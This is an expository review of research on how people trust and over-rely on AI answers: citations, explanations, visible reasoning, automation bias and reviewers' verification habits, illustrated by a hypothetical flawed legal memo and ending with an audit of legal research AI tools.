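Automation researchers have long debated a similar question. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, illustrate it with a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver who loses trust only in the cruise control has *component-specific trust*, while one who also loses trust in the car's other automated systems has *system-wide trust*.

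In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate, so an unreliable aid lowered their trust in a reliable one. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that the 2009 participants all came from one university and that the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

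Later studies used more gauges and got similar results. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, each with an aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The imperfect aid reduced people's reliance on the perfect ones, and it did so more when it gave false alarms than when it missed failures.

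Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake trusted the plane's other automated devices less. A survey of 120 people about a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light had a similar result. Both situations were imaginary. The reaction also isn't obviously foolish, since the same company presumably maintains the oxygen masks and the landing gear.

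Experienced operators may be better at judging each device separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which the U.S. Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, and in four of the missions one drone was faulty. The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The pilots were also told to watch each drone for errors, which might lead anyone to judge the drones separately. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication.

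In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found that an unreliable drone did make people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. Either the pilots' expertise or their instructions could explain why they reacted differently.

System-wide trust may be common, but these experiments show distrust spreading from a bad device to good ones. The danger with a legal memo is that readers will extend their trust in good citations to bad advice. If people form one estimate of reliability for the whole system, both should happen, as with the earlier reader who expected 84% of a mixed answer to be correct. They would overrate the bad parts most when good parts greatly outnumber them. The eight aids in the experiment by Tunstall and colleagues were about 96% reliable on average, so someone who expected that from each would overrate the faulty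 one by 26 percentage points.

Another possible explanation for the results is that a failure makes people wary of everything nearby, but successes never make them more trusting. In the surveys by Rice and colleagues, people who felt most negative about automated devices failing lost the most trust, which fits general wariness at least as well as it fits averaging.

### The halo effect

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to showing that trust spreads from strengths to weaknesses. The researchers had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math, and estimate how well a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either another person or an AI system chosen to be about as accurate as the people in each subject. Two-thirds of the participants saw their partner's real score after every set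 of 12 questions.

These participants noticed some of their partner's strengths and weaknesses, but they expected an AI's abilities to be much more correlated than a person's, when in fact the two were about equally correlated. Even after 16 sets, their estimates for each subject stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they overestimated it in its weakest subjects and underestimated it in its strongest. They may have thought of an AI as having one general level of intelligence.

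This resembles the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of someone changes how people judge their particular qualities. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with a college instructor who had a European accent. He acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students didn't realize that their overall opinion had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him.

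A halo effect is different from using citations as evidence about advice that you can't assess. The students could see and hear the instructor, and their impression of him changed how his accent sounded to them. If accurate citations worked this way, Ms. Ortiz would not only assume that the advice was good but also find the memo's argument more convincing as she read it, and she might overlook that *Delgado* was about an apartment. The comparison is loose, because Nisbett and Wilson varied how friendly a person was, not how accurate. Kelly and colleagues studied accuracy, but their participants predicted scores and did not evaluate arguments.

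### From separate tasks to parts of one answer

None of these experiments tests whether being able to check more of an answer changes a reader's trust in the rest of it. There are reasons to expect more carryover within an answer than between tasks. Biswas and colleagues gave participants a tutorial before each new task, which clearly separated the tasks. A legal memo has no such break. *Delgado* is also part of the argument for withholding rent, so a reader who confirms that the case exists may feel they have confirmed some of the argument too.

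Some readers may carry over less trust because they have heard that chatbots are good at finding things but poor at judgment, or because they decided beforehand that only a lawyer can give legal advice. And if most readers already expect the citations to be real, accurate citations may add little trust to carry over.

An experiment could settle this fairly directly. Researchers would need legal memos that specialists had already graded, half with sound advice and half with unsound advice. Every participant would read a memo with citations, because readers might trust footnotes whether or not they can check them. One group would look up the citations and find them all correct. A second would read the same memo without access to a database. A third would look up the citations and find one that was wrong. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the advice was sound and decide whether to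 bet money on it.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether successful checks raise trust in the advice, but not whether they raise it too much. To test that, participants would also need to know how the memos were produced. Half of them could first study past memos written without a tool that corrects citations, like those in the earlier example, while the other half studied memos written with one. After a successful check, the first half should raise their estimate from 70% to 78%, and the second half should stay at about 70%. If both halves raised their estimates equally, participants would be trusting accurate citations without considering whether a tool had corrected them.

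Participants should also have to look for the weakest point in the memo's argument. If those who had confirmed the citations were less likely to notice that the rule might not cover shops, that would suggest a halo effect. Researchers could not learn this by asking participants whether the citations had influenced them, because the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study were wrong about what had influenced them.

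## What do citations and shown reasoning do to trust?

Researchers have come closer to this experiment by changing what appears alongside a single answer, such as its citations or the reasoning behind it.

A citation can affect a reader in three ways. If a chatbot cites a case only when it has found one that supports its claim, a citation gives Ms. Ortiz evidence that the claim is right even if she never opens the case, because right claims get citations more often than wrong ones. If the chatbot cites a case for everything it writes, the citations make wrong claims look as good as right ones. Either way, a citation may let her catch an error, for example if she opens *Delgado* and learns that the tenant rented an apartment.

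A single rating of trust can't distinguish between these effects, so researchers have to measure how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Citations or reasoning that only signal reliability make readers accept more of both, while those that expose errors make readers accept fewer wrong answers.

### Footnotes that few readers check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people type ten questions of their choice into a website. ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when the participant pointed the mouse at it. Some people got links relevant to the answer, while others got random links from other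 participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

The cited answers were no better than the others. ChatGPT wrote all the answers in the same way. For the cited ones, software then searched Google for the finished text and attached the top results. Readers who never opened the citations could reasonably, but wrongly, take them as a sign that the system had looked something up before answering.

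The paper's evidence that citations increased trust even when they were random is weaker than its abstract suggests. In the main analysis, a citation added 0.39 points to trust but a random one lost 0.27 of that, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. The paper doesn't report a test of that gain. Its only direct comparison with answers without citations covers random citations that participants checked. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers with none, and this difference could also be due to chance.

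It is also unclear why random citations lowered trust at all. Participants could recognize one only by pointing at it, and they pointed at a citation in just 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77%. If the whole penalty came from that tenth of the answers, it would have to be about 2.7 points per answer. Yet checked answers with random citations scored less than a point below the average cited answer. Perhaps the people who got random citations happened to be stricter raters. The analysis counts ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more reliable than they are. The same problem affects the estimated effect of citations in general, although that effect is larger.

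In this experiment, "checking" a citation meant only that the mouse passed over its number. The participant may not have opened the page, and some checks may have been accidental. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Five numbers give a curious reader more to look at, but they also make it more likely that the mouse will pass over one by accident.

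Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but they chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to cause checking, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means monitoring them less. A disappointing link could also lower the rating, or a strange answer could both lower it and prompt the check. To find out, researchers would have to randomly choose which readers check. One clue is that participants who had pointed at a random citation did not trust later answers significantly less, but there were so few such cases that the analysis could have missed a moderate drop.

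### Irrelevant citations win votes

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a more natural setting. They ran a public website where people asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. Only 19% of the questions were requests for a fact. Others were requests for recommendations, analysis or guidance, so the questions were closer to Ms. Ortiz's situation than trivia is.

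Across about 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into the odds that one beats the other. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so a one-unit lead on the normalized citation measure would multiply an answer's odds of winning by e^0.209, or about 1.23.

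They then used a language model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had 0.27, and those that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. So voters appear to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

This is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. An answer that cites many loosely related pages may also be more thorough, and longer answers won more often too. Some citations marked irrelevant were attached to inferences that went a little beyond the source, and voters may have liked those inferences. A vote also doesn't measure belief, since someone might prefer an answer because it offers more to read. The votes still matter if developers use them to train models, because a model could learn to add citations whether or not they support anything.

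### When sources expose a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from "Theta," a fictional AI that was right half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

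| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants who saw an answer without an explanation or sources agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more willing to accept whatever Theta answered, raising agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering it with wrong ones by 10.

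Whether sources or an explanation works better depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, people with sources alone end up with the right answer 73.4*p* + 31.8(1 − *p*) percent of the time, and people with an explanation alone do so 78.2*p* + 17.2(1 − *p*) percent of the time. These are equal when *p* is about 0.75. Above that, explanations produce more right answers overall, although people still catch fewer of the AI's errors. This assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, which the experiment didn't test.

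Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those who had no links. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even so, people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

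Those who clicked also thought Theta had justified its answer less well. As with the ratings in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, doubt could have caused the click or resulted from it. But participants clicked about equally often for right and wrong answers, so they don't seem to have been more suspicious of the wrong ones beforehand. On a seven-point scale, clickers rated the justification 0.8 points lower than non-clickers for wrong answers, but only 0.25 points lower for right ones. This suggests that reading the sources changed some people's minds.

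These conditions made errors unusually easy to catch. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate, so a reader could often settle the question by opening one. *Delgado* can't cover later cases or show whether withholding rent is worth the risk for Ms. Ortiz. A citation can make all of the memo's advice look better, but a reader who opens it can catch only the errors that the cited page reveals.

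### Accurate facts with the wrong conclusion

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The figures were about right, but they imply a share of roughly half.

Participants agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some participants clearly did the arithmetic, and one pointed out that two-thirds would be about 66%. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

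Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the memo's problem, in which the facts are accurate and the conclusion is wrong. Discouragingly, about 70% of participants accepted a conclusion that the answer's own facts ruled out. The memo would be even harder to judge correctly, because its worst fault is an omission, so even a careful reader would have no contradiction to notice.

### Longer explanations and confident wording

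An explanation may persuade people partly by being long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people estimate the chance that an AI's answers were correct. The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

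Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, a difference that is probably due to chance.

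The AI systems' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. In a related experiment with ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored about 0.75 or higher. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones. People did better in these cases, which shows that confident wording informs readers when it depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

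But knowing when to doubt an answer did not help people find a better one. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's probability. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI. Likewise, if the memo began with "I am not sure," Ms. Ortiz would have a good reason to see a lawyer but still wouldn't know whether to pay her rent in June.

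Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested whether confident or hesitant wording affects people's acceptance of an AI's answers when the wording is unrelated to accuracy. They showed 68 people answers to factual questions, each with a few steps of reasoning that were either sound or contained a deliberate mistake. They added a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the hesitant one.

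The quality of the reasoning made a smaller difference. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They could have noticed the mistakes and still had good reason to accept the answers. In the researchers' example, the AI's first step places Miami in California, but its answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. Anyone who knows where Miami is can accept that answer and ignore the reasoning.

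In that experiment, the conclusion was right and a supporting fact was wrong, which is the reverse of the memo's problem. The result suggests that people trust a right conclusion somewhat less when its support contains a visible mistake. It doesn't show how much more they trust a wrong conclusion when its support is accurate.

### Watching the model reason

Many AI systems now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some show it to the user in full or in summary. Like a citation, this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested whether seeing the reasoning helps. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those on the law school admission test, along with a chatbot that got five right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw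 the full reasoning before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Compared with bare answers, summaries raised trust without helping people solve more problems. This comparison is the least confounded because GPT-5 produced both.

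People who saw the full reasoning overestimated their scores the most. They did worse than the other groups but didn't think they had done better. The reasoning itself may not be the cause, because it came from a different, smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but participants could keep asking the chatbot questions, and one model may have been more helpful in conversation.

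Overestimating your own score isn't quite the same as trusting the AI too much. Participants overestimated by almost two problems even when they saw no reasoning. In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores. After following the memo's argument, Ms. Ortiz might likewise feel that she had understood the law but be no better at judging whether it applied to her.

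In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly answered questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants were unlikely to be able to solve themselves. Half of the answers were right. Some participants saw the answer alone, and others saw it with the full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an explanation defending the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

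The explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%. With arguments on both sides, participants accepted 68% of right answers and only about 47% of wrong ones. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who saw the two-sided version, compared with 53.8% for those who saw the answer alone. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided version also led them to reject more wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

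If two-sided explanations work this way, they would suit Ms. Ortiz, who has more to lose from bad advice than from a delay. An argument against withholding rent might include the fact that *Delgado* concerned an apartment, which she could confirm by reading the case. But an AI can also write a plausible argument against good advice, and participants who saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than those who saw only a defense.

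## Why do reviewers stop at the easy checks?

Readers in most of these experiments could have checked more than they did, and many never opened a source. Psychologists studied similar behavior in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots existed. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes two mistakes people make with automated aids. In an *omission error*, they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, they follow the aid's instruction without checking other information, or even though other information contradicts it.

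Ms. Ortiz could make either error when she relies on her memo. She makes an omission error if the memo leaves out a later case on shop leases and she never looks for one. She makes a commission error if she reads *Delgado*, sees that the tenant rented an apartment, and still follows the memo's advice to withhold her rent.

### Gauges that nobody looked at

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. Each of 80 students flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker, the student had to press the right button. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid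 could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or map.

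On average, they believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated it, probably because the joystick needed constant attention and obeying the aid needed almost none.

In Skitka's figures, students without the aid did better only on the events where the aid failed, though the abstract of the published paper reports simply that they did better. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got 88.67 right and those without it got 83.68. A student who always followed the aid would have got 88. The aided students caught almost half of its twelve failures, but they lost nearly as many points by getting events wrong when the aid was right.

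So reliance helped in this experiment, where every event counted equally. It can do more harm than good when the errors affect the part that matters most. For example, eight correct claims out of nine won't help Ms. Ortiz much if the wrong one is the advice to stop paying rent.

Automation researchers also use the term *complacency* for poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions don't prevent them.

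That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. Working in pairs reduced neither. Omission errors are probably harder to train away because a suspicious person can double-check an instruction but has nothing to check when an alert is missing.

### Physicians with wrong advice

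Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

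The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The ten correct suggestions may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones, just as accurate citations lead a reader to trust the rest of a page. But all the radiologists saw the same ten, so the experiment can't show how much difference this made.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

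Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

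The comparison group received correct AI advice rather than none. Part of the gap may come from missing out on good recommendations, and the trial can't show whether the flawed ones left physicians worse off than having no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The 2025 trial also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped, if at all.

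### What a check costs the reader

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the trouble.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

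Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. Spelling out the route in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance, presumably because following the words was about as much work as solving the maze. In one version, the highlighting turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

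*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, either there was no such improvement or the explanation may not have caused it. This pattern fits their argument closely, but they sorted the experiments themselves and could see the results, which may have influenced the sorting.

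They also suggest a variation on the maze that fits legal research well. Suppose there are three exits and you want the nearest. If the AI draws the route to one of them, you can confirm that the route works, but you would need to see the shortest route to each exit to know which is nearest. *Delgado* is like the single route. Ms. Ortiz can confirm that it leads to the memo's conclusion, but she would have to see the competing cases to know whether a better one leads to a different conclusion. Some questions, which psychologists call *judgmental*, have no demonstrably correct answer, so no explanation could make their answers easy to verify.

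Later work only partly supports the view that reviewers stop because further checking takes too much effort. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people catch AI errors. Features that make checking easier, such as source citations, reduced reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings did. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations as conflicting. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks, put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

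Some people skip even the easy checks. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three of them incorrectly. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked every answer, while others checked none. Their existing opinions of chatbots predicted how much they checked better than any feature of the answers did.

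That doesn't rule out effort as the reason, because each question paid only 10 pence and even a quick search may not have seemed worth it. But it suggests that people decide whether to check partly out of habit, before they have seen what they would be checking. They may also copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in a simulation that making checks easier did not by itself prevent widespread overreliance when people followed colleagues who used unchecked answers. Showing people that others were checking worked much better, though the model's predictions still need testing against real workplaces.

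### An hour with twenty citations

Reviewers also have to choose between checks. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that readers can make some checks of a scientific paper by skimming it, but have to work through its argument to make others. The same is true of a legal memo.

Suppose a lawyer has an hour to review a memo with twenty citations. Each takes three minutes to look up, so checking all twenty takes the whole hour. The memo's conclusion rests on two of the cases, and each would take 25 minutes to read. If the lawyer does all the lookups first, there will be no time left to read either case.

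The lawyer could read the two cases first. Reading them also confirms that they exist, and it leaves ten minutes to look up three other citations. The table compares the two plans, assuming that two of the twenty citations are fake and could be anywhere in the memo.

| | Look up everything | Read the two main cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on lookups | 60 | 9 |
| Minutes on reading | 0 | 50 |
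| Citations confirmed or exposed | 20 | 5 |
| Chance of finding at least one fake | 100% | 45% |
| Chance to notice that a main case is about apartments | None | Good |

The second plan is much better for judging the advice, but it isn't safe for a lawyer about to file the memo's arguments in court, where a single invented case can bring a penalty. Doing both properly would take 104 minutes. A lawyer with only 60 minutes has a strong reason to choose the lookups, because a fake citation is embarrassing and easy for others to discover, while a poor choice of authority may pass as a difference of opinion.

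If the memo's writer used a lookup tool like the one in the earlier example, the lawyer could spend an hour confirming that twenty citations are accurate and learn almost nothing about the advice.

Standard guidance can also lead reviewers to stop at the easy checks. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students to verify every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates, because so many are false. It also tells them not to spend equal effort on every tool and task. Both are sensible, but a student with a deadline may check only the references.

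Software could do the lookups and free most of the hour, but the lawyer might not use that time to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, asked 26 filmmakers, journalists and other storytellers to develop ideas for climate stories with an AI that quoted research documents. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary version and 20 minutes with one that checked every quotation against its source and underlined the quotation in green, yellow or red. Clicking a quotation in the second version opened the source at the relevant passage.

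With the colors, participants pointed at citations and quotations about 21 times on average, compared with 3.5 times without them. They opened sources 2.6 times, compared with 1.8, a difference that could easily be chance, but visits shorter than 30 seconds clearly increased. Their trust in the AI nevertheless rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. Several said they would have read the sources or checked facts elsewhere with more time.

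Some of this extra trust may have been deserved, because the researchers reviewed the 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong. But a green line means only that the words appear in the source, which could still be a poor basis for the story. The colored version also had other new features, including a map of the documents, so the colors may not account for the whole increase in trust.

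### Answering an easier question

A shortage of time can explain why a lawyer reads neither case, but not why the lawyer might then feel that the memo has passed review. *Attribute substitution*, an idea Kahneman and Frederick (2002) set out in *Representativeness Revisited*, might explain that feeling. People faced with a hard question often answer an easier one instead, and they may not notice the switch.

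In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers had little to do with each other when the happiness question came first, but were closely related when the dating question came first, as if students had used their dating lives to work out how happy they were.

Someone reviewing a memo also faces an easy question just before a hard one. After confirming that all the citations exist, they may use that answer to decide whether the advice is sound. This is only a hypothesis. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that varied the type of content people were looking at, so it isn't clear that readers generally check citations more than inferences, let alone why.

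Researchers could distinguish substitution from saving effort by offering readers a large reward for catching bad advice. Readers who skip the cases to save time know the advice is unchecked, and should admit it if asked, so the reward should lead them to read the cases. Readers who have substituted one question for the other should be confident in the advice and see nothing left to check, so the reward should affect them much less. The storytellers' higher trust fits substitution, but it also fits the simpler idea that people form one impression of the whole system.

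Publicity could have the same effect without any substitution. Blanchard and colleagues use the term *category-based skepticism* for doubt that comes from knowing that some kinds of content are especially error-prone or important. Lawyers have heard a lot about invented cases, so they may have learned to doubt citations and little else.

People's accounts of their own habits point the same way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. The 38% figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which people pointed at a citation in fewer than a tenth of the answers that had one. One selective checker said they verified more when a mistake would matter more, when they were less able to settle the question from their own knowledge, and when the answer seemed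 illogical. The first two rules would lead Ms. Ortiz to check the advice, but the third would not, because withholding rent from a negligent landlord doesn't seem illogical.

### When people rely on AI too little

People also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* recounts that access did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The physicians either rejected some of GPT-4's right answers or didn't ask in a way that produced them. Later trials have found larger benefits when physicians had training in AI or used it in a workflow designed for collaboration.

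Physicians also don't necessarily copy a chatbot in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where software did little better than guessing at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly recommended what the physicians would have done anyway.

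Fok and Weld point out that following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, it is reasonable to follow it when you are unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand, though few readers have a record of past legal advice to base that expectation on.

Psychologists call the opposite tendency *algorithm aversion*: avoiding an algorithm even when it outperforms people, typically after seeing it make a mistake. *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* tested 35 students who matched rotated images, saw an automated aid's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. In most situations, a wrong suggestion lowered trust more than a right one raised it. Students did worst when their first answer was wrong and the aid agreed with it.

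People seem to become averse to an algorithm only after they see it make a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during their main maze trials because people react so strongly to seeing such mistakes. Overreliance is more likely when mistakes are hard to see or when people are too busy to look. Prior beliefs also matter. Some participants in a study by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot.

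A reader might reject a legal memo's sound advice because of a wrong page number, which is easy to see. The same reader might not notice that the memo applies a case about apartments to a shop until a judge rules against the tenant.

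## How often do legal research tools cite real law and misstate it?

Measuring how often AI tools misuse real cases requires reading the cases they cite. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination-Free?* for three retrieval-based products from the two companies that dominate American legal research: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guides by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The researchers tested all three between March and May 2024, so the results describe old products.

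### An audit of 202 questions

The researchers registered their questions before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that the tools got wrong.

| Class | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Is it attempted arson to try to burn down your own warehouse if you wrongly believe that this is arson? |
| A particular place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of states accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
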